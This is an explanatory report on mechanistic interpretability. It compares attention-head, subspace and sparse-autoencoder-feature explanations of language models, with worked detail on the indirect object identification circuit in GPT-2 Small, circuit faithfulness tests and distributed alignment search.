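# Attention heads, subspaces and sparse autoencoder features as units for explaining a neural network, and whether their findings can be reconciled

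## What are the three views, and what does each one claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers try to describe the steps a trained language model takes from input to answer in terms a person can follow. The model performs many millions of arithmetic operations for every word, so they have to group the numbers into parts and explain what each part does, but they disagree about what the parts are.

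Some researchers explain a network in terms of the components of its architecture, chiefly attention heads. Others look for a subspace, a part of the network's internal state that carries one variable of a proposed algorithm. A third group trains a second network to break the internal state into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. This report calls these approaches the object view, the subspace view and the feature view, though these are not established terms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort the field in a similar way, by what each approach treats as the object of explanation, and they regard the approaches as compatible descriptions at different scales. Whether particular findings fit together is a harder question, and the answer depends on what each approach measures.

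### The inside of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, and much of the relevant work uses it. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector, as it develops through the model, the residual stream. Twelve layers act on it in turn. Each has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running sum:

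$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are what each layer's two blocks added. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, using weights that stay the same for every input.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final token's stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This step is linear apart from a rescaling, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits a logit into separate contributions from each head, each MLP block and the starting vector. This shows, for example, how much one head directly raised the score of "Mary". A head can also affect the score by changing what later heads do, but the split counts that effect in the later heads' contributions.

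An attention block consists of twelve heads, which makes 144 in the whole model. Heads move information from one token position to another, whereas an MLP block works on each position alone. At position $i$ a head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream. $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and the head's QK weights set it by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The OV weights, $W_{OV}$, fix what the head copies from the positions it attends to. A head is also narrow: it squeezes each vector of 768 numbers down to 64 and then expands the result again, so everything it can ever add to the stream lies in a 64-dimensional part of the space.

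An MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a typical ratio. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's 768 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

### Directions, subspaces and superposition

A direction is a fixed pattern of weights over the 768 coordinates. For example, the unembedding has a direction for "Mary", and the further the residual stream at the last token points along it, the higher the logit of "Mary". A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of several directions, such as the 64-dimensional space that a single head writes into.

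There is no particular reason to expect any single one of the stream's 768 coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

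Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. In GPT-2 Small, this would mean that 768 dimensions hold, say, ten thousand distinct properties of the text, with little interference as long as only a few are present at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as unproven. Two findings support it: single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and dictionary methods have recovered millions of directions, many of them easier to interpret than neurons. But the survey also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though the network has more than enough room to represent them separately, and it notes that dictionary methods can return readable features even where there is no superposition. The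 feature view relies heavily on the hypothesis, since without it there would be less reason to learn a dictionary larger than the space it describes, while a claim about what a head does could be true whether or not the hypothesis is.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test a claim about a unit by interfering with it during a run and observing the output. One method, ablation, removes the unit's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero, to see whether the model still predicts "Mary". But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeroing, so they instead replaced a head's output with its mean over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information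 that some name belongs in this place, but removes which name it is and whether any name occurred twice.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on a sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", save one head's output, and insert it into a run on the same sentence ending "John gave a drink to". If this makes "John" more likely relative to "Mary" as the next word, the head's output carried something the answer depends on.

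Neither test alone shows what that something is, so Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. They also point to self-repair, in which later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, so the measured effect reflects both the head's own contribution and the response of the rest of the network.

### One task, three descriptions

The sentences about Mary and John come from indirect object identification (IOI), a task on which Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and which later researchers have studied using very different units. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A short algorithm can solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated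 name 99.3 per cent of the time, by 3.56 on average, although the mean probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

The task suits this kind of work because an experimenter can vary one thing at a time. Swapping the first two names to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" puts the repeated name first instead of second, but the answer is still "Mary". A difference in the model's activations between the two versions reflects the order of the names, since the same name repeats in both.

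A researcher who takes the object view would report that certain heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues make this claim about heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). They call these Name Mover Heads and place them in a circuit of 26 heads.

On the subspace view, the finding would be that a few dimensions of the stream at the last token hold the repeated name's position. If so, replacing only those dimensions in the run on the original sentence with their values from a run in which the repeated name comes first should switch the model's answer from "Mary" to "John". Distributed alignment search (DAS) is an optimisation method for finding such dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that information about the repeated name's position had more effect on where the Name Mover Heads attend than information about which name it was, which gives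 some reason to look for these dimensions.

The corresponding claim on the feature view would be that particular features respond to a repeated name, so they are inactive at the first "John" and active at the second. This example is hypothetical. The features would come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found interpretable SAE features for IOI in GPT-2 Small, but they gave less control over the model than features that researchers built using labels.

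| | Object view | Subspace view | Feature view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | An attention head, sometimes an MLP block or neuron | A linear subspace of an activation, at a chosen layer and token position | One unit of a large dictionary, with a direction and a rule for its strength |
| **Architectural or learned** | Architectural | Learned, usually from labelled pairs of inputs | Learned, from unlabelled activations |
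| **Hypothesis needed in advance** | No; one can test every head and interpret the important ones afterwards | Usually: a variable and an algorithm that uses it | Not to train the dictionary; labels come afterwards |
| **Fixed across inputs** | The weights are; the attention pattern, and sometimes the role, is not | The subspace is; the value in it changes | The dictionary is; the set of active features changes from token to token |
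| **What a claim asserts** | This component does this job in this behaviour | Changing this part of the activation changes this variable and leaves the others alone | This unit is active when the input has this property; that the model uses it is a further claim |

Some of these entries reflect common practice more than necessity. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for instance, looks for subspaces without choosing a variable first, and proposes them as basic units in place of neurons or sparse features. The row on where units come from is important because it affects what can be doubted about a unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as architectural coordinates, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Head 9.6 is known to exist, so only its role is in doubt. With a learned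 unit, the label may be wrong, and the unit itself may also be a product of the method that found it.

### The choice of unit is open

That researchers have to choose a unit, and have no agreed way to do so, is the starting point of Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Earlier surveys had grouped interpretability research by method. This one groups it by mediator, a term from causal analysis for an intermediate node through which an input affects an output. A neuron, a head, a whole layer, a subspace or a direction can each serve as one. To measure how much a mediator $Z$ matters on a given input, one takes an output metric $m$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and computes the indirect effect:

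$$\text{IE} = m(Z = z) - m(\text{do}(Z = z'))$$

$z$ is the mediator's value in a normal run, $z'$ is some other value, and "do" means that the experimenter imposed the value. Ablation and activation patching are ways to supply $z'$. The formula applies equally well to any unit, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

According to Mueller and colleagues, a good explanation should use little of the network, hold over a wide range of data, pick out only the phenomenon in question and stay faithful to the model. How readable it must be depends on the purpose of the study. For example, someone who already has an algorithm in mind can test it with units that would mean nothing on their own, because the algorithm gives them their meaning.

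An earlier version of the survey, by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), recommends different units for different goals. An exhaustive search over components may be enough to find where in a model something happens. Subspaces may be the right choice for testing a definite hypothesis about the algorithm. Fine-grained learned directions, such as SAE features, are a good starting point when there is no strong hypothesis and computing power is plentiful. Each option has drawbacks. Heads almost always have several functions, a search for a hypothesised variable does not help choose the next hypothesis to try, and SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, with no list of true features to check them against.

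Other researchers treat the choice of unit as something to test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) holds that any way of dividing a network into features is a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. Hu and colleagues recommend looking at the neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the wider population also carries the computation, and those who find a population-level structure should check whether a few neurons would explain the behaviour just as well. Researchers are also still proposing new units. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis built on the wrong basic units will fail, and proposes its own unit, the product of a vector for a role and a vector for whatever fills that role.

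### When two claims differ

Two teams that study IOI with different units will publish results that sound different even if both are right, and sometimes only the names differ. A one-dimensional subspace is a line, and so is the set of vectors that an SAE feature can add to its reconstruction. If DAS and an SAE arrive at the same line in the same layer, they have found one direction under two names, although the SAE feature also includes a rule for when it is active. It is at least as common for one name to refer to several things. Wang and colleagues use "features" to mean meaningful directions. Barez and colleagues use it to mean geometric structures in activation space that correspond to concepts and affect behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace as a feature, interpretable or not, and warn that words such as "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism"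 can refer to different quantities in different papers.

In other cases the claims describe one computation at different levels of detail. *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposes head 9.6, one of the Name Mover Heads, and reports separate directions within it for separate functions, including entity salience and the start of a sequence. This shows that the claim that head 9.6 copies names is incomplete, but doesn't refute it. The two accounts are compatible only if the directions together produce the effect that the object view attributes to the head, which an experimenter can check.

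Units at different levels also need not match one to one. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. Each factor has its own subspace in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, but the factors can still share heads. This is a conflict only if someone infers separate heads from separate subspaces.

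Claims contradict each other when they predict different results for the same intervention on the same inputs. Suppose one researcher claims that only a certain subspace carries the repeated name's position at a certain layer and token. At the same layer and token, another researcher patches a group of SAE features whose directions lie entirely outside that subspace, and the patch still transfers the position. At least one of them is wrong, and restating one claim in the other's terms won't resolve the conflict.

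Two findings can clash in this way only if their claims are equally strong. Joshi and colleagues grade evidence on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. They say that training an SAE and labelling its features by the usual methods provide evidence of association, while ablating a circuit provides evidence about an intervention. A network can represent information that it does not use for the task, so one researcher may report that a feature is active on repeated names, and another that ablating it leaves the answer unchanged, without contradiction. They would contradict each other if the first researcher had claimed that the answer depends on the feature.

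## What does it show to name an attention head?

Researchers named attention heads before anyone had traced a circuit through a language model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, labelled heads by where they attended. A head counted as positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90 per cent of the time. Other heads followed a grammatical relation or attended to the rarest word in the sentence. Such a label doesn't describe what the head copies from the position it attends to. Later researchers therefore also ablate or patch the head, work out what it contributes to the output scores, and test whether the named heads together can do the task.

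### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into attention weights, and uses the weights to mix what it copies:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ (leaving out a normalisation step), $d$ is the width of the head, and $h_i$ is the output described earlier. Each matrix is the product of two smaller ones. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ compares a "query" from the position that is attending with a "key" from the position it might attend to. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ reads a "value" from the attended position and writes it back into the stream.

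Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which causes mistakes in their one-layer models. When a head attends to "keep", what it writes depends only on "keep", not on the word it is attending from. So a head that helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also make "keep in bay" more likely.

The formulas also show how one head can influence a later one. It can change the later head's queries or keys, which affect where that head attends, or its values, which affect what it copies. To explain a head's role, a researcher has to find out which of these routes the model uses.

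### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found.

Simple ablation can't show which later components a head affects directly, because removing a head changes everything after it. "Interpretability in the Wild" uses path patching instead. To test whether head $h$ directly affects some receiver, such as the final logits or the queries of a later head, the researchers run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then rerun the IOI sentence with $h$ set to its value from the other version and every other head frozen at its original value, and record the resulting value at the receiver. In a final run, they change only the receiver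 to that recorded value and let everything after it recompute. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls, the direct path from $h$ to the receiver matters.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token caused a large drop. These heads put an average attention probability of 0.59 on the name that should come next. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's unembedding direction (correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and looked for the same name among the top five tokens. It was there more than 95 per cent of the time for all three heads, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The label "Name Mover" rests on this evidence. Two more heads, 10.7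 and 11.10, attend in the same way but lower the attended name's score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

The Name Movers have to attend to "Mary" and not to "John", so Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries. They found four, which attend mostly from the last token to the second "John". Patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called the four S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name.

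These heads could be sending the repeated name itself, or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, reversing only the name information took it to 1.77, and reversing both took it to −3.16, so that the model preferred "John". A simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

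$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for the reversed one, and 0 for an unrelated name.

The position information comes from heads at the second "John". Some attend straight back to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which researchers already knew for a different function: when a token recurs, they attend to whatever followed it last time and predict that it will follow again. Here they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and the S-Inhibition Heads use their output as a pointer. Patching both groups with activations from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads, compared with less than 8 per cent when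 the sentences had a different repeated name in the same position.

| Class | Heads | Attends from and to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Records at "went" which word came before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to first "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
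| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to second "John" | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Final "to" to various names | Makes up for missing Name Movers |

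The evidence is weaker for some rows than for others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time to check whether the Duplicate Token Heads' QK weights detect matching tokens, or whether their OV weights copy positions. The circuit also contains no MLP blocks, although the model needs them. Removing every MLP block after the first took the logit difference to −1.1.

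A transformer can solve a symbolic version of this task without heads like these. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on this version, which has six names and 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer and two heads got every sequence right. One head's output lies closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's lies closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one, so when the model adds them the incorrect name roughly cancels. This model has no chain of heads passing pointers. The roles in GPT-2 Small are therefore a fact about that model, which nobody could have inferred from the task alone.

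### How well the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads together by replacing every other head with its average. Write $F(M)$ for the full model's mean logit difference and $F(C)$ for the circuit's. The measure of faithfulness is the gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46, \qquad F(M) = 3.56$$

The circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads and with only two of the induction heads, had performance that differed from the full model's by just 0.1. So a good score does not show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

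For that reason they also tested completeness, which requires that removing any set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model leave the two performing alike. This held when they chose $K$ at random or removed whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets that left a gap between the two of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing. Their third test, minimality, was whether each head contributes anything, and every head accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference in some setting.

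The explanation made a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary IOI sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

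The 87 per cent also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a score, including what value to substitute, at which token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections but ablated whole heads, which leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those outside their circuit. Their score is therefore evidence for the list of heads more than for the connections between them. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

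A circuit's size is just as sensitive to the faithfulness target. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the smallest IOI circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent. An adversarially trained version of the model needed only 2,000 to reach 95 per cent. A small circuit may account well for most of a behaviour while the rest is spread across much of the network.

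### Backup heads, and heads with several jobs

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers by accident. To check that they had found every Name Mover, they removed all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had changed their behaviour. Head 10.7, for example, normally lowers the score of the right name, but now raised it. Wang and colleagues classed as Backup Name Movers the eight strongest contributors that did not already belong to another class. Four of these behave much like Name Movers even when no heads have been removed, two copy both names equally, and two follow the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guess that the backups arise from dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

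This is a strong case of self-repair. A researcher who ablated the Name Movers and looked only at the model's answer would conclude that they hardly matter, even though path patching shows that they produce most of it. The result also suggests that a loose group of heads moves the name, and that no single head is necessary.

The opposite problem is that one head can have several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used learned features to examine what each head in GPT-2 Small writes. The top ten features were all closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two different things. For example, head 10.2, a Backup Name Mover in the IOI circuit, copies digits on other text and helps to predict the strings of encoded characters at the ends of some web addresses. Ablation also supports these last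 two jobs, since ablating 10.2 hurt both predictions more than ablating any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head in another model that makes the next item in a sequence more likely (after "First", "Second"), completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens.

"Backup Name Mover" thus describes what head 10.2 does on one kind of sentence. Ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that the result therefore shows that the head is important, but not which function it serves. Some researchers respond by splitting heads into smaller parts or looking for attention patterns spread over several heads. A later section covers both approaches.

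### Does the head carry the computation?

Suppose a head passes the usual tests. Ablating it damages one task in particular, a simple classifier can identify the task from its activation, and restoring the original activation repairs the damage. A natural interpretation is that the head holds the instruction for that task, such as "add". If so, moving its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

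Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this on three models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with seven to eight billion parameters, and on five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and kind of problem, he zeroed heads one at a time and picked the five whose removal hurt performance on that kind most relative to the other kinds. He then compared the effect of moving an activation between prompts with that of several control patches. One control used a source prompt with the same operation as the target, and another used a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation.

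In Qwen, ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the top head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then patched that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 in the control, where the patch came from a prompt asking for the same operation as the target. The patch had therefore carried over a good deal about the source prompt in general, but nothing specific to addition.

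Other cases failed more plainly. In Llama, restoring one head's activation across the prompt repaired all of the damage on digit problems, but moving it to another prompt changed the relevant score by 0.001. Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads whose activations repaired at least 70 per cent of the damage when restored across the prompt, but none cleanly transferred its operation to another prompt.

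A negative result like this is informative only if the method can find a transferable state where one exists, and Quirke ran two checks. In the first, he added a vector known to carry a task to Qwen prompts that did not specify the task, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is the harder condition under which the heads were tested. In the second, he trained three copies of a small transformer on addition and subtraction. One copy developed a compact state for the operation, and his intervention on it switched the operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. The other two copies never formed a strong state of this kind, so they could not be used to test the method.

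Both checks involved the residual stream, so neither shows that the method would detect a transferable state in a head's output. Quirke acknowledges this and reports that the full test reached only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem, with 25 items per kind of problem, and that the head results lack complete confidence intervals. The instruction could also sit in MLP blocks, in directions of the residual stream, or in several heads jointly. The study does establish that necessity, readability and repair, even together, don't imply that a head carries a reusable operation, so that claim needs its own test with controls.

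### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit named after a task should appear on most examples of the task, and it should matter more for that task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties on six tasks and five models, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the largest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

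With heads and MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of the units in each example's set. With neurons it covered 3.9 per cent. To measure specificity, they zeroed circuits and compared the damage:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

$\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing the circuit for task $B$. A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than other tasks' circuits do. For heads and MLP blocks the average gap was 0.7 percentage points, and for neurons it was 29.4. A second method of estimating effects gave 5.4 and 26.8. So the coarse circuits were stable across examples but hardly specific to the task, and the neuron circuits were the reverse. (Whether neurons make better units overall is a question for later.)

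Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, so it is less damaging to claims about heads than it sounds. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task. It is more worrying that the circuits depended so much on the method used to find them. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical), while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

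Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied heads alone and found them much more specific. Zeroing five heads in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model cut accuracy on a set of maths word problems by 60.5 points, but cut the average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0. Across the six models they tested, the loss on the maths problems ranged from 22.8 to 60.5 points. They had first excluded a few "universal heads", which harm performance on many tasks when zeroed. Zeroing one of these, in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on maths and 37.9 on the general benchmarks.

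The two results are probably compatible. Five hand-filtered heads are a much smaller target than a tenth of all heads and MLP blocks, and arithmetic may be an unusually localised skill. Addition was also the exception in Li and Subramani's data, where zeroing the components found only in its circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. But a head that looks specific to maths when compared with a reading test can look broader when compared with questions about time. When Quirke ablated the heads he had selected for arithmetic in Qwen, exact answers fell by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on control problems, mostly ones about clock times. Such heads are also not enough to do the task. Bair and colleagues found that performance was quite poor when they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others.

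### What a head claim establishes

A well-tested claim about an attention head identifies where a computation passes. In the IOI circuit, information about the first "John" reaches the last token through heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and changes where heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend. Path patching directly supports this claim for these sentences and this choice of ablation, and the claim would still hold if each of those heads turned out to do other things in other contexts.

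Naming an attention head does not by itself show what its output encodes. Patching a head replaces its whole 64-dimensional output, so everything in that output changes at once. Wang and colleagues could separate the name from the position only by writing sentences in which the two varied independently. Even then, they could not say exactly what the position signal was. They suspect that it is mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57. Finding out how the model represents that distance means looking for the part of the activation that changes with it.

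## How is a causal variable located in a subspace, and when does the result mislead?

A researcher who takes the subspace view looks in GPT-2 Small's last-token activation for the subspace that represents the position of the repeated name.

Optimisation can now find such subspaces automatically. But because it selects directions only by whether patching them produces the right output, it can find one that works through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text. The right output is therefore not enough to show that the model stores the variable there.

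### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is an activation patch whose effect the researcher predicts in advance. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that includes the variable of interest. For IOI, the algorithm could record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then output the name in the other position.

The experiment needs two inputs, such as the base "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the source "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The repeated name comes second in the base and first in the source. With its position variable set to "first", the algorithm run on the base outputs "John", the second name. The researcher then patches the part of the activations thought to encode the position from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network also answers "John".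 If the patch merely copied the source's answer, the network would answer "Tom" instead.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{b \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{b \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$, $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the patched network, and $H_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm with its variable set to the source's value. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 100 per cent means the algorithm's output matched the network's in every intervention tested.

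The score depends on which part of the activation the researcher swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2 \sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20° + x_2 \cos 20°$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them, and $h_1$ might store the first. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If $h_1$ stores the first input, replacing it with its source value should change the answer to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

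The guess fails because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". So the network stores the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

### Learning the subspace

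Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in the same paper. It uses gradient descent to learn the right rotation of an activation, which a researcher can't guess in 768 dimensions.

The researcher first chooses a site, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS then learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the coordinates without changing lengths or angles. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both activations, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back:

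$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = R^\top\left(P_k R\, h_s + (I - P_k)\, R\, h_b\right)$$

$P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. When $k = 1$, this reduces to a shift along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + \left(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\right) v$$

The network then finishes its run from the patched activation. The loss is small when it gives a high probability to $y^*$, the answer that the algorithm predicts:

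$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\left(y^*_{b \leftarrow s} \mid b,\; h \leftarrow h_{b \leftarrow s}\right)$$

DAS trains only $R$, which determines where the variable is claimed to be, and keeps the network's weights fixed. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had used interchange interventions to train the network itself to implement a chosen algorithm.

Finally, the researcher measures IIA on pairs not used in training. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained a single direction for the position variable in IOI on 200 pairs from two sentence templates, then tested it on a third template. Training took less than a minute on one graphics card.

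DAS thus requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, pairs of inputs with known counterfactual answers, a site and a value of $k$. Researchers usually try several sites and values of $k$. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over $k$, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. The rotation also restricts DAS to linear subspaces. This restriction is deliberate, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map could align any network with any algorithm.

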